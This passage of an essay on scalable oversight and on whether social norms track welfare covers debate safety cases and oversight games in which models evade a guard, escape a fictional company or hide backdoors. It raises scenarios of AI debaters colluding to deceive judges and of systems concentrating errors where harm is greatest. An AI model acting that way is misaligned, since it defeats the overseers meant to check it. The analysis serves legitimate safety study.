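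A third approach is to make no claim about the objective and keep checking the answers. The prover-estimator theorem fits this approach. If its assumptions hold with high enough probability, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε on questions of the kind used in training, but the theorem doesn't establish why she does so. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. Any such case can avoid the question of objectives only if the debates cover everything important that the system does.

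Even then, a guarantee about averages leaves room for harm. With ε at 0.001, up to one answer in 200 could be wrong, and a system with a harmful objective could give its wrong answers in the cases where they would do the most damage. The guarantee would be adequate for a system whose individual mistakes are easy to repair, but not for one that could cause a disaster with a single answer.

### Who certifies the assistant?

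AI assistants are learned systems too. If overseers need an assistant to certify a system, and another to certify each assistant, the process never ends.

One reply is to begin with an assistant weak enough for people to check. It oversees a slightly stronger system, which then oversees the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this would work. They had 14 language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight:

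- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players.
- In Debate, the Guard judges between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden flaw.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company, and another model decides what happens.

From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the measure of skill used in chess, for each model in each role:

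P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H and G are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard. A player rated 400 points higher than its opponent wins about 91 per cent of the time. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis barely did. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards.

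Every step in a chain of overseers has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. Suppose a game gives Guards a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and general ability translates fully into skill. A Guard then wins half the time against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, the Guard has a 76 per cent chance of winning each step and a 58 per cent chance of winning both. With three equal steps, the chance of winning all of them is 56 per cent. Intermediate overseers therefore help only a little in this game, and in games that favour Houdini a single step is best.

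For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best chain of overseers would succeed 13.5 per cent of the time in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code, 9.4 per cent in Wargames and 51.7 per cent in Debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would get 50. These estimates are rough because the strongest model they list is only 274 points above the weakest, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The models were also playing roles, and all date from early 2025 or before. The estimates are poor forecasts for current systems, but they show that a chain of overseers doesn't automatically close a large gap.

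Adding more AI judges helps if their errors are independent. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three will be right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of seven 71 per cent. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right 60 per cent of the time however many judges there are. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in final accuracy when they increased panels of AI judges from three to seven.

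Separately trained assistants seem more useful than copies of one model. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. Among the copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots that a mixed panel wouldn't reveal.

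Debate offers a different way to end the regress. No assistant has to be honest if each does best by exposing the other's errors, and a person can make the last check. But the proofs assume that debaters try to win, and a system trained with rewards for winning need not have winning as its goal. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. To rule this out, overseers would have to establish that at least one debater is trying to expose the other. A debater's record in debates that people could check wouldn't establish this, because a debater that cooperated only when people couldn't catch it would have the same record.

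## Whether group norms serve welfare or members' predictions of it

Honest AI assistants could tell overseers more about what a system has done, but overseers would still judge it by their own standards. Many of those standards are social norms they learned from a group. An overseer who applies these norms is drawing on evidence about welfare, perhaps unknowingly, if the norms persist because they make people's lives better. But if they persist because people expect them to work, or expect others to approve, the overseer may be passing on an old mistake.

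### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a precise definition in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). It covers situations in which people's interests partly conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to such a situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- Empirical expectations: they believe that enough other people follow it.
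- Normative expectations: they believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may reward or punish them accordingly.

A norm differs from a habit because people's preference for following it depends on what others do. People brush their teeth whether or not anyone else does, but someone who wanted pay to reflect education wouldn't ask for it if all their colleagues went by seniority.

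Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm changes people's preferences. Two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, they get 3 each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. Someone who cares only about these payoffs won't cooperate, because refusing gets them 1 more whatever the other person does. A person who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual refusal second, exploiting the other person third and being exploited last. This person cooperates only if they expect the other to, so two such people may cooperate or refuse, depending on what they expect of each other.

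A norm can exist when nobody is seen to follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and expect a favour in return. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. They hid these activities because they knew what the norms of reciprocity would require of them.

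The definition of a norm requires certain beliefs about other people, which may be false. It does not mention welfare or specify why a norm has lasted.

### Three explanations of why a norm persists

Suppose that villagers expect every new mother to drink a herbal tea for a month, and criticise families who don't provide it. The custom may have lasted for any of three reasons:

- The tea makes mothers healthier. Families who served it did better and others copied them, perhaps without knowing why they did better.
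- Villagers predict that the tea will make mothers healthier.
- Villagers predict that their neighbours would disapprove if they stopped.

All three can be true at once. If the tea works, people may notice, recommend it, and come to disapprove of anyone who skips it. We would have to change one thing at a time to find out which reason keeps the custom going.

Suppose a trader secretly replaced the active herb with an inert one. Under the first explanation, the custom would lose its support and might slowly fade. Under the second, it would continue until the villagers noticed. If a doctor instead convinced each family in private that the tea was useless, they would stop serving it under the second explanation. Under the third, they would carry on until they learned that their neighbours had changed their minds too.

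### The case that norms serve welfare

Many social scientists have thought that norms exist because they are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes several versions of this view. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that situations like the prisoner's dilemma generate norms that solve them. In such situations, everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each person is tempted not to. A norm backed by sanctions removes the temptation.

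The sociologist James Coleman explained who would want such a norm. When an activity affects other people and the person doing it neither bears the harm nor shares the benefit, the people affected have a reason to impose sanctions or offer rewards. Suppose a fisherman uses a fine net that catches young fish, which five neighbours would otherwise have caught later. The neighbours have good reason to demand a rule against fine nets, because it would leave each of them better off by 1. The fisherman would be worse off by 2, so the total gain would be 3.

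But they would have the same reason to demand it if it made him lose 8, and the group would then lose 3 overall. Coleman's argument explains why people want to regulate each other, but it doesn't show that the resulting norms raise total welfare.

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson hypothesised that members of close-knit groups develop norms that maximise the total welfare they get from everyday dealings with each other. In such a group, people meet repeatedly, know who did what, and can punish each other informally. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, list gossip, insults, ostracism and the destruction of property among the sanctions that scholars have documented.

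Close-knit groups also tend to share the burden of a rule. If all six people in the example fish, and the rule restrains each of them once, then each loses something once and gains 1 five times. If the loss is 2, everyone is better off by 3. If it is 8, everyone is worse off by 3, so nobody has a reason to support the rule. The welfare claim is strongest in this case because the people who enforce the norm also experience its full effects.

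A norm that looks unfair may still be useful. In sharecropping, a poor tenant keeps part of the harvest and so bears part of the risk that it fails. A rich landlord could more easily bear all of that risk and pay the tenant a fixed wage. The economist George Akerlof argued that sharecropping is nevertheless more efficient, because a landlord who can't observe how hard a tenant works can reward effort by sharing the crop. Sharecropping can therefore raise production, but whether it makes tenants better off depends on how much of the extra crop they keep and how badly a failed harvest would hurt them.

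### Why a benefit may not explain a norm

The social theorist Jon Elster is among those who reject explaining a norm's existence by its benefits. Even if a norm serves a purpose, that is usually not why it arose. The 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds that an institution's function explains its origin only if somebody designed it to serve that function, and nobody designs most social norms.

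A norm's benefit could still explain why it persists, but only if the benefit somehow keeps people following the norm. People might notice that the norm helps them, or groups without it might fail. Unless we can identify such a process, a norm's existence is no evidence that it is useful.

Many norms are harmful, including those that discriminate against women and minorities. Others, such as loyalty within the Mafia, help a group's members at the expense of outsiders. These are compatible with Ellickson's hypothesis, which concerns only members' welfare. A defender could also say that discriminatory norms arise in groups that aren't close-knit, or in which some members have too little power to punish others. This defence narrows the hypothesis so that it no longer covers norms from large and unequal societies, where many overseers' norms come from.

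Harmful norms don't necessarily die out faster than useful ones, because people's expectations of each other can maintain either kind equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes that corruption can bring a society to the brink of collapse without people abandoning it. The prisoner's dilemma shows how such a norm can persist. Two people who would both follow a norm of cooperation may each expect the other to refuse. Both then refuse and get 1 each instead of 3, since either would get 0 by cooperating alone.

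It is also hard to call a norm the best way to achieve a goal that norms partly define. For example, whether a division of land is fair or an act of revenge is sufficient depends on what the group already considers fair or sufficient.

Useful norms may still persist because they are useful, but the claim that norms serve welfare needs a mechanism. The most obvious candidate is people's own judgement of what works.

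### Subjective selection

The anthropologist Manvir Singh has developed this idea into a general theory of culture. Singh (2022), in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, defines subjective selection as the retention of practices that people perceive as satisfying their goals. The argument has five steps:

1. People pursue goals. Natural selection gave them broad ones, such as food, status and security, and they adopt narrower ones as means, such as finding a tree with ripe mangoes.
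2. They judge practices by how well these seem to serve their goals. They may remember what paid off before, or work out what is likely to happen from their beliefs about the world. They judge other people's practices in similar ways when deciding whether to copy them.
3. They keep, adjust and pass on the practices that seem best.
4. Over generations, this produces practices that seem more and more effective.
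5. People everywhere have similar goals and find similar things convincing, so societies that have had no contact develop similar traditions.

The process is subjective because both the goals and the judgement of success depend on human psychology. People often judge correctly; hunters, for example, can tell which of two spears is better at killing deer. But people have historically found it hard to recognise the value of washing their hands or boiling water. They can also find useless methods convincing if these fit what they already believe. In Song dynasty China, rain rituals involving lizards became popular because lizards resemble dragons, which people associated with rain.

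Singh's *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025) applies the theory to traditions that appear almost everywhere. One is shamanism, in which a specialist enters an unusual state to deal with spirits and offers services such as healing. A survey found shamans in more than 90 per cent of 47 cultures. On Singh's account, illness and bad weather matter greatly and are hard to control, so people will try methods that might work. Specialists compete for these clients, and those who seem least like ordinary people are the most convincing. In field experiments in Mentawai, Indonesia, participants inferred supernatural power from a shaman's self-denial. This supports the claim about what clients find convincing, but it isn't direct evidence that shamanism spread for that reason.

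The belief that gods or spirits punish people who wrong others is closer to a social norm than going to a shaman is. According to a leading theory, such beliefs spread because groups that held them cooperated better and outcompeted their neighbours. Singh points out that researchers increasingly dispute whether the beliefs make people more cooperative. He proposes instead that people promote the beliefs because they expect them to make others behave. That expectation could sustain the beliefs even if it were wrong.

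One objection is that "people kept it because it seemed useful" could explain any custom. Singh replies that a good explanation has to name the goal and say what makes the practice seem to achieve it, which makes the explanation testable. For example, people should rely on a practice less if researchers make it seem less effective without changing how well it works, or if someone offers an alternative that seems better.

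### What critics would add

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2025 article and followed it with 27 commentaries in July 2026. Most commentators agreed that goals and evaluations matter, but many thought the theory left something out.

One proposed addition to Singh's account is objective constraints. People can't live on something that merely seems like food, and they stop trusting a canoe that sinks. Singh's article already includes the laws of physics among the things that determine which practices seem to work. How much these laws constrain people's judgements depends on the practice. People can quickly see that a canoe is bad, but a bad rule about raising children may do its harm slowly, and parents may blame something else.

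Power can also keep a norm in place against most members' predictions. If a village's elders think it useful that young men hand over most of their catch, and can punish anyone who refuses, the rule may last even if most villagers correctly predict that it will make them worse off. The rule then matches the elders' prediction rather than that of most villagers, so an overseer who learned it would have learned what suited the elders.

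One commentary presents subjective selection as a mechanism by which selection between groups works, rather than a replacement for it. The two can operate together. If villagers copy a richer village's rules because the rules seem to have made it rich, their individual judgements spread the norms of a successful group. Singh objects to theories that rely on objective benefits alone. He argues that they often fail to explain why people, who consider what they give up, would put effort into customs whose benefits they can't see.

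Critics also question whether people's goals come before the norms that serve them. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems* argues that people learn many of their goals from each other, and that these goals change along with the practices that serve them. Another commentary points out that norms influence which goals people pursue and what they think works. A custom of lavish weddings may lead families to want to impress their guests, and then seem useful because it lets them do so. The families get what they want, but that is weak evidence that the custom improves their lives.

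In his reply, Singh treated many of these disputes as signs of wider disagreements about how to study culture. In the 2025 article, he had accepted that many processes contribute to widespread traditions but argued that subjective selection is the most important. To support that claim, researchers would have to show both that subjective selection could have produced each tradition and that the other processes contributed less.

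### How useless practices gain good reputations

A practice can seem useful to the people who keep it without being useful, because the reports they rely on may be a biased sample. Suppose 100 people take a useless remedy for an illness from which 60 of them would have recovered anyway. Half of those who recover recommend the remedy, but only one in ten of the others complains. That gives 30 recommendations and 4 complaints, so 88 per cent of the reports are favourable. Even if the remedy were harmful and only 40 people recovered, there would be 20 recommendations and 6 complaints, so 77 per cent of the reports would be favourable.

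De Barra and colleagues (2014) found evidence of this bias in online reviews of medical treatments, where reviewers reported better results than participants in clinical trials experienced. A treatment can gain an undeserved reputation in this way even if every reviewer is honest.

A norm is also hard to test when everyone follows it. If every family serves the tea, villagers never find out how mothers would do without it. If a few families refuse, they may be unusually poor or isolated, and their mothers may do worse for that reason, which would make even a useless tea look effective.

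People can also misread the evidence about whether others follow a norm. Bicchieri's example is a norm against sex before marriage. Because people can't observe compliance directly, they may judge it by its expected consequences, such as few teenage pregnancies. If couples use contraception, pregnancies will be rare even if many people break the norm, and others may wrongly conclude that almost everyone follows it.

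A practice can even survive among people who doubt that it works. Suppose a failed harvest would cost a farmer 100 times as much as a ritual. The ritual is worth performing if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing a failure, so a farmer who thinks it will probably do nothing may still sensibly keep it. Singh uses this kind of hedging to explain why people adopt ineffective methods when a lot is at stake. People who watch the farmer perform the ritual every year could easily assume, wrongly, that the farmer is convinced it works.

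### Norms that people wrongly believe others support

Under the third explanation, people follow a norm because they predict that others approve of it. McAdams and Rasmusen point out that esteem depends on what people believe about others' opinions, not on the opinions themselves. People can therefore try very hard to avoid disapproval that hardly anyone would feel.

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people behave alike and privately think alike, but each believes the others think differently. Bicchieri describes how this might happen with the veil. Suppose most women in a community dislike having to wear one, but none says so. Each sees the others wearing veils, infers that they do so from religious conviction, and concludes that they expect the same of her. So she wears one too, and the others take this as further evidence of conviction.

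The women can't infer approval from veiling for the same reason that the overseer in the corridor couldn't tell whether an agent was optimising for the coin. If women wear the veil whether or not they approve of it, seeing another woman in a veil doesn't change the odds that she approves.

Surveys have found such misperceptions. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple. All said yes, but they estimated that only 50 per cent of other landlords would. If the answers were honest, the landlords underestimated each other's tolerance by half. But some may have wanted to appear more tolerant than they were, and saying yes did not commit them to renting.

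People can act on the approval they expect rather than on their own opinions, even when they predict that approval correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur of people with little prejudice against black Americans. When their behaviour would be highly visible to a community that opposed integration, they were much more willing to act in ways that preserved the status difference between white and black people than in ways that reduced it. The community's hostility was real, so this isn't a case of pluralistic ignorance. But an observer who inferred these people's values from their public conduct would have been wrong.

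Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) went further and corrected people's beliefs. They found that most of the young married men they studied in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many similar men did. Men who learned the true level of support became more willing to help their wives look for work. This is close to the test the herbal tea example called for, because the researchers changed what the men believed about other men's opinions without giving them new information about the effects of women's employment. Some men may still have changed their own opinion after learning how many others supported women working, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the second explanation from the third.

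A norm that depends on such a mistake can end suddenly. Bicchieri hypothesises that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because people don't see each other breaking them, and may collapse once everyone learns how common violations are. If she is right, a norm's long survival may show only that people had little chance to find out what others thought or did.

Pluralistic ignorance can affect the ratings that train AI systems too. A rater may mark an answer as offensive because she expects other people to be offended, although she isn't offended herself.

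### Rules whose content does not reveal their function

A rule can also look pointless and still be useful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules from what they call silly rules. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people, while following a silly rule, such as a dress code, brings them no material benefit. The researchers stress that silly rules may mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

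Their example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, use only dark ones, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried a total of 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. The men mock one man who makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, which shows that these practices are norms and not just habits.

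Why would a group enforce rules like these? Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that they show people whether others are willing to enforce rules at all. In their model, members of a group meet in pairs. One is the potential victim of a violation and the other is a bystander. If the bystander is the kind of person who punishes violations, an outsider obeys the rule, and otherwise the outsider breaks it. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. If a fraction θ of the members are punishers, an important interaction is worth on average

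θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

to the victim, before any costs. With 60 per cent punishers this is 0.2, and with 40 per cent it is −0.2. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members punish, but nobody knows the true fraction. Members have to estimate it from the bystanders they meet, and can leave at any time.

One more non-punisher does little to discourage members who have already seen many. Someone whose experience amounts to 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates that 60 per cent of members punish, and one more non-punisher lowers that estimate only to 30/51, or 59 per cent. The researchers then imagined a shock, such as an upheaval in the group, that leaves members with the same estimate but much less confidence in it. They represented this as experience of 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. A single non-punisher then lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40 per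 cent, and the member may leave a group that is still worth belonging to.

Silly rules let members observe bystanders more often without risking a loss as a victim. Suppose the shaken member then watches nine interactions under silly rules and sees six punishers and three non-punishers. The member's estimate returns to 7.2/12, or 60 per cent, which is reason to stay.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members. When members had become unsure how many others were punishers, but 60 per cent still were, groups in which 90 per cent of interactions involved silly rules held together better than groups with fewer silly rules. About three quarters of them survived for 250 time steps, with an average population of 50. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, the groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which was also an advantage in the model because members did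 better by leaving. Both results held only when signalling a willingness to punish was a very small burden on members. When members were already confident about the fraction of punishers, silly rules had only drawbacks, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink or collapse.

So a rule with no direct benefit can raise members' welfare in a way that an observer couldn't see from what the rule requires alone. The members might not see it either. An Awá man may think dark feathers are proper for a hunter without knowing that mocking bright ones reassures his neighbours that promises will be kept.

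Elster's objection applies here as well. The model shows how silly rules could be beneficial, but doesn't establish that the Awá keep their arrow rules for that reason. Without further evidence, anyone could defend any pointless custom as a signal. The model also doesn't count the burden of obeying against the group's welfare, because the people who obey or break the rules in it aren't members of the group. For a man who spends hours on arrows he will never use, or a woman who has to wear a veil she dislikes, that burden may be the rule's largest effect.

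Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system which learns norms by watching what people enforce may treat every enforced rule as equally important. This would do little harm while the system could follow all of them. But if following them all became too burdensome, it might cut back on important and silly rules alike, even though people would be better off if it gave up the silly ones first.

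## The cultural-evolution account of what norms track

The Awá's arrow rules might help hold their groups together without anyone knowing it. Cultural group selection is one process that could preserve a norm because of such a hidden benefit. In this process, norms spread because groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because outsiders copy or join those groups. Darwin similarly argued in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes.

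### The argument and its missing premise

The argument that lasting norms help groups to succeed has four premises:

1. Groups differ in their norms.
2. The differences persist, even when people move between groups.
3. A group's norms affect its success, which means how well it survives, grows, and attracts migrants and imitators.
4. Selection between groups outpaces change within them, so a helpful norm spreads faster than people abandon it.

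*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* sets a lower bar for saying that cultural group selection is happening at all. Groups must differ in some cultural trait, and the variants must spread between groups at different rates. But selection can occur and still be too weak to determine which norms prevail, so the argument needs the fourth premise.

To conclude that norms serve welfare, we need a fifth premise, that whatever makes a group successful also makes its members' lives go well. The other four premises don't support it. Suppose two valleys each have 100 people, and each person has a welfare of 7. One valley adopts a norm of marrying young and having many children. A generation later it has 200 people, but the land is crowded and each person's welfare is only 3. The valley's total welfare has also fallen, from 700 to 600. But it now has twice as many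 fighters as its neighbour, and if it conquers that neighbour, its norm will spread.

The plausibility of the fifth premise depends on how norms spread. Conquest and population growth favour norms that produce strong or numerous groups. Migration is more closely connected to welfare, because people tend to leave groups where life is bad. Imitation favours traits that outsiders can see and associate with success. In the lobstering study's illustration, one gang of fishers can copy another's use of radio because the antennas are visible. Outsiders can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it may spread only because groups without one fail. Migrants and imitators also have to judge which groups are doing well, so both routes involve subjective selection. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* adds that traits people learn from each other can spread like a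 virus, regardless of their carriers' well-being.

### How punishment can stabilise almost any norm

Migration is a problem for the second premise. If selfish people can move into a cooperative group and do better than its members, the difference between groups will disappear. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, explains that this is why genetic group selection probably had little effect on human evolution. Cultural differences can survive migration if newcomers adopt the local norms, and punishment gives them a reason to.

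*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models of punishment published in 1992 by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory. In one, punishers force free riders, who share in what the group produces without contributing, to cooperate. While punishers are rare, each can gain at least as much from the extra cooperation as it loses by punishing. Once punishers are common, other people can cooperate and leave the punishing to them. Punishers then become rarer and free riding becomes advantageous again, so the population settles into a mixture of punishers, cooperators who don't punish, and free riders. Henrich and Boyd (2001) make the underlying point that punishment is a public good, because people who never punish also benefit from it.

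In the other model, people also punish anyone who fails to punish. Suppose a person loses 2 points by obeying a rule, 1 by punishing someone and 5 by being punished. Someone who breaks the rule keeps 2 points but loses 5. Someone who ignores a violation keeps 1 but loses 5. As long as everyone else obeys and punishes, each person does best to do the same. The rule's benefit isn't part of this calculation, so punishment could sustain a useful rule, such as one requiring people to repair a canal, or a harmful one, such as one requiring them to bind their daughters' feet.

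Punishment explains why a norm might be stable, but not why one stable norm is more common than another. In 1990, Boyd and Richerson proposed that selection between groups could explain the difference. Groups settle on different stable norms, partly by chance. If groups with one norm die out less often or send out more migrants, that norm can spread through the whole population. Punishment has already removed the advantage of breaking the norm, so selection between groups doesn't have to overcome a steady loss of the norm within them. This can work even when groups are large and many people migrate, as long as people adopt local norms quickly relative to the rate at which newcomers arrive.

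Krasnow and colleagues question whether real people punish those who fail to punish. They simulated groups of 5 to 25 agents over 10,000 generations without assuming that they do. Agents could punish free riders some of the time, and punished free riders would then cooperate whenever their punisher was present. In some simulations, agents also moved between groups. Punishment and cooperation evolved because they benefited the individuals who practised them, so group selection may not be needed to explain cooperation. However, agents couldn't punish cooperators, so the simulations are a poor guide to how harmful norms persist.

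The evidence about real punishment is mixed. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) points out that people punish others for not cooperating even when they interact only once and so can't expect better treatment later. Smith replies that in experiments designed to separate the explanations, people punished selectively, in ways that brought them more cooperation in future. He also cites a survey of 60 societies, which regarded much the same things as moral, including helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. That agreement is surprising if punishment can stabilise any behaviour, although groups with worse norms may already have disappeared.

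### Selection between groups and change within them

The fourth premise compares two rates of change. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, puts both into one sum. Richerson (2003) uses Price's approach for any level above the individual, so the groups could be clans, firms or nations. Let p be the fraction of a group that follows a norm, Δp the change in that fraction within the group, and w the group's success. Then

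change in the norm's overall frequency = Cov(w, p) / w̄ + E(w × Δp) / w̄

where w̄ is average success. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if groups in which more people follow the norm tend to be more successful. The last term is the average change within groups, giving more weight to successful groups.

Suppose three groups of equal size follow a norm at frequencies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their success is 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. For every ten members now, they will have 10, 11 and 12 in the next generation. The average frequency is 0.5 and the average success is 1.1, so

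Cov(w, p) = [(−0.1) × (−0.3) + 0 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3] / 3 = 0.02

Dividing by 1.1 gives a between-group gain of about 0.018. If nobody changes their behaviour, the norm's overall frequency rises from 50 to 51.8 per cent.

If following the norm is a burden and its frequency falls by 0.03 within every group, the overall change is 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012. The norm then declines even though groups where more people follow it do better. If punishment makes breaking the norm just as burdensome as following it, the loss within groups disappears and the norm spreads.

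The gain also depends on how much the groups differ. Researchers measure this with F_ST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups. In the example, F_ST is 0.24. If the norm's frequencies in the groups were 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 and it helped groups just as much per follower, F_ST would be about 0.007 and the between-group gain only 0.0005. Even a very small loss within groups would outweigh that gain.

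Welfare affects the result only if it affects w or Δp. Smith points out that a successful firm's practices can spread to other firms without its employees having more children than anyone else. The practices could just as easily spread without making the employees happier, if other firms notice only the profits.

### Evidence from Kenya and New Guinea

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) studies four ethnic groups of herders in northern Kenya, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid each other's livestock. It uses the views of 759 people on 49 norms to calculate F_ST, a measure of how much groups differ. F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups. For comparison, the largest genetic F_ST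 in a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002. This is good evidence that groups can differ enough in their norms for selection between them to matter.

Handley and Mathew then tested the prediction that if competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should feel most obliged to help those who are culturally similar to them, even strangers. Participants heard 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm another person, for example by giving an injured man a lift to hospital. When F_ST between the two people's groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted probability that a participant would endorse cooperation fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect.

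The result supports the theory, but other explanations remain. Groups that live further apart also differ more culturally (a correlation of 0.93), so the effects of culture and distance are hard to separate. Distance had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for cultural difference, and differences in raiding norms were less closely correlated with distance (0.63). The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although the clan was culturally closer to them. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have chosen this policy because their smaller, weaker group needs the Samburu's friendship.

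The study also recorded what people endorsed, not what they did, and the two can differ. Smith gives the example of Mukogodo parents in Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. In *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, Gomila reports that fieldwork in these two multi-ethnic regions failed to confirm two of the theory's central predictions.

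Even if competition shaped the Kenyan norms, it may not have made herders better off overall. When a raid succeeds, one group gains the animals that another loses, and people on both sides may die. A norm that makes warriors braver can spread because its followers win raids, while leaving the whole region poorer and more dangerous than if nobody raided.

Researchers need to know how fast groups replace each other to establish that selection between groups outpaces change within them. Soltis and colleagues examined this in 1995 using evidence on group extinction in New Guinea. Smith concludes from their work that a cultural trait would probably take more than 500 years (20 generations of 25 years) to spread through conflict between groups. He adds that victorious groups often absorb the people they defeat, so a norm can die out even though most of its followers survive.

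Change within a group can be much faster. In the 1970s the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was overfishing its waters. After about ten years of trial and error, the villagers agreed on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. They didn't copy a more successful village or replace a less successful one. Selection through migration or imitation can also take much less than 500 years, but Smith doubts that it explains how quickly people adjust their cooperation to local conditions.

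### Useful customs that people don't understand

Defenders of cultural evolution often point to customs that protect people who can't explain why the customs work. In Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea creatures. Some have told anthropologists that eating shark would give a baby rough skin like a shark's. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports Henrich and Henrich's finding that the taboos single out the most toxic species. According to *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024*, the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to 7.

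An overseer who dismissed the taboo because of the story about shark skin would expose women to a real danger. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* reports that fishing families in Madagascar associate eating dolphin and moray eel with witchcraft, and fear that a mother who eats crab will have a baby that dribbles. It suggests that such taboos may still protect mothers and babies from some physical dangers.

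But other pregnancy taboos do harm. The Ethiopian study lists taboos on milk, eggs, fruit and vegetables, and cites evidence that food taboos contribute to undernutrition in mothers and unborn children. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, some women blamed their children's ringworm on fish, potatoes or peaches that mothers had eaten during pregnancy, although nobody has established that these foods cause such problems. Women who follow a harmful taboo may be as sure of it as the Fijian women are of theirs. An overseer therefore can't assume that an old, unexplained custom is useful, and needs evidence about its effects.

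Joseph Henrich's other well-known example is manioc, or cassava, a root crop that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Amazon process it in several laborious steps, and researchers have not found among them the disorders associated with heavy manioc diets in Africa. Henrich argues that individuals could hardly have worked out the whole procedure alone, because the harm from skipping a step may take years to appear. On this view, people do better to copy the tradition than to drop steps that seem pointless.

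Critics think people could have learned much of this by observation. In one outbreak of manioc poisoning, dizziness and vomiting began four to six hours after the meal. Growers could also compare bitter varieties, which need extensive treatment, with sweet ones, which are safe after peeling and thorough cooking. They bred the plant for thousands of years, which suggests they knew a good deal about its properties. The Tukanoans may also have evolved greater resistance to cyanide, although this is conjecture.

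The critics' argument is strongest for severe poisoning, because slower harm is much harder to trace to its cause. Soaking manioc for about a day can halve the cyanide, which might prevent obvious illness but leave enough to do harm over many years. The critics' more general point is that people may have discovered a method by careful experiment and passed on the steps without the reasons. If so, the fact that nobody understands a custom now is not evidence that nobody understood it when it began, or that selection between groups produced it.

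### Rules that suit the people who enforce them

The punishment models leave out the motive Coleman stressed, that people enforce a rule because they benefit when others obey it. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, build their self-interested enforcement hypothesis on this motive. They assume that people can tell how others' behaviour affects them, prefer behaviour that benefits them, and try to enforce it by punishment, reward or deception. They also assume that some people are better able to enforce their preferences than others. The content of a rule should therefore depend on who has this power and how far people's interests overlap.

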